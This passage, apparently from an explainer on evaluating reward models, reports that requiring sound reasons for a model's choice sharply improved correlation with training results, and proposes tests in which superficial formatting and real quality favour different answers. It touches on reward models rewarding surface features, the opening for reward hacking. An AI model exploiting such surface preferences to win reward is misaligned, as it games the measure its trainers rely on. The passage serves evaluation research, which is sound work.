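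When a choice counted as correct only if the reason for it was also sound, the score's correlation with training results rose from between 0.22 and 0.38 to more than 0.9. This result seems to rest on only about seven reward models, including some that Lai and colleagues had trained specifically to give better reasons. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

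Many reward models output a score without an explanation, as do hand-written reward functions. A tester can look for the same fault in them by choosing comparisons where the superficial feature and the real quality favour different answers, such as a sympathetic answer in plain prose against a cold one with bullet points.
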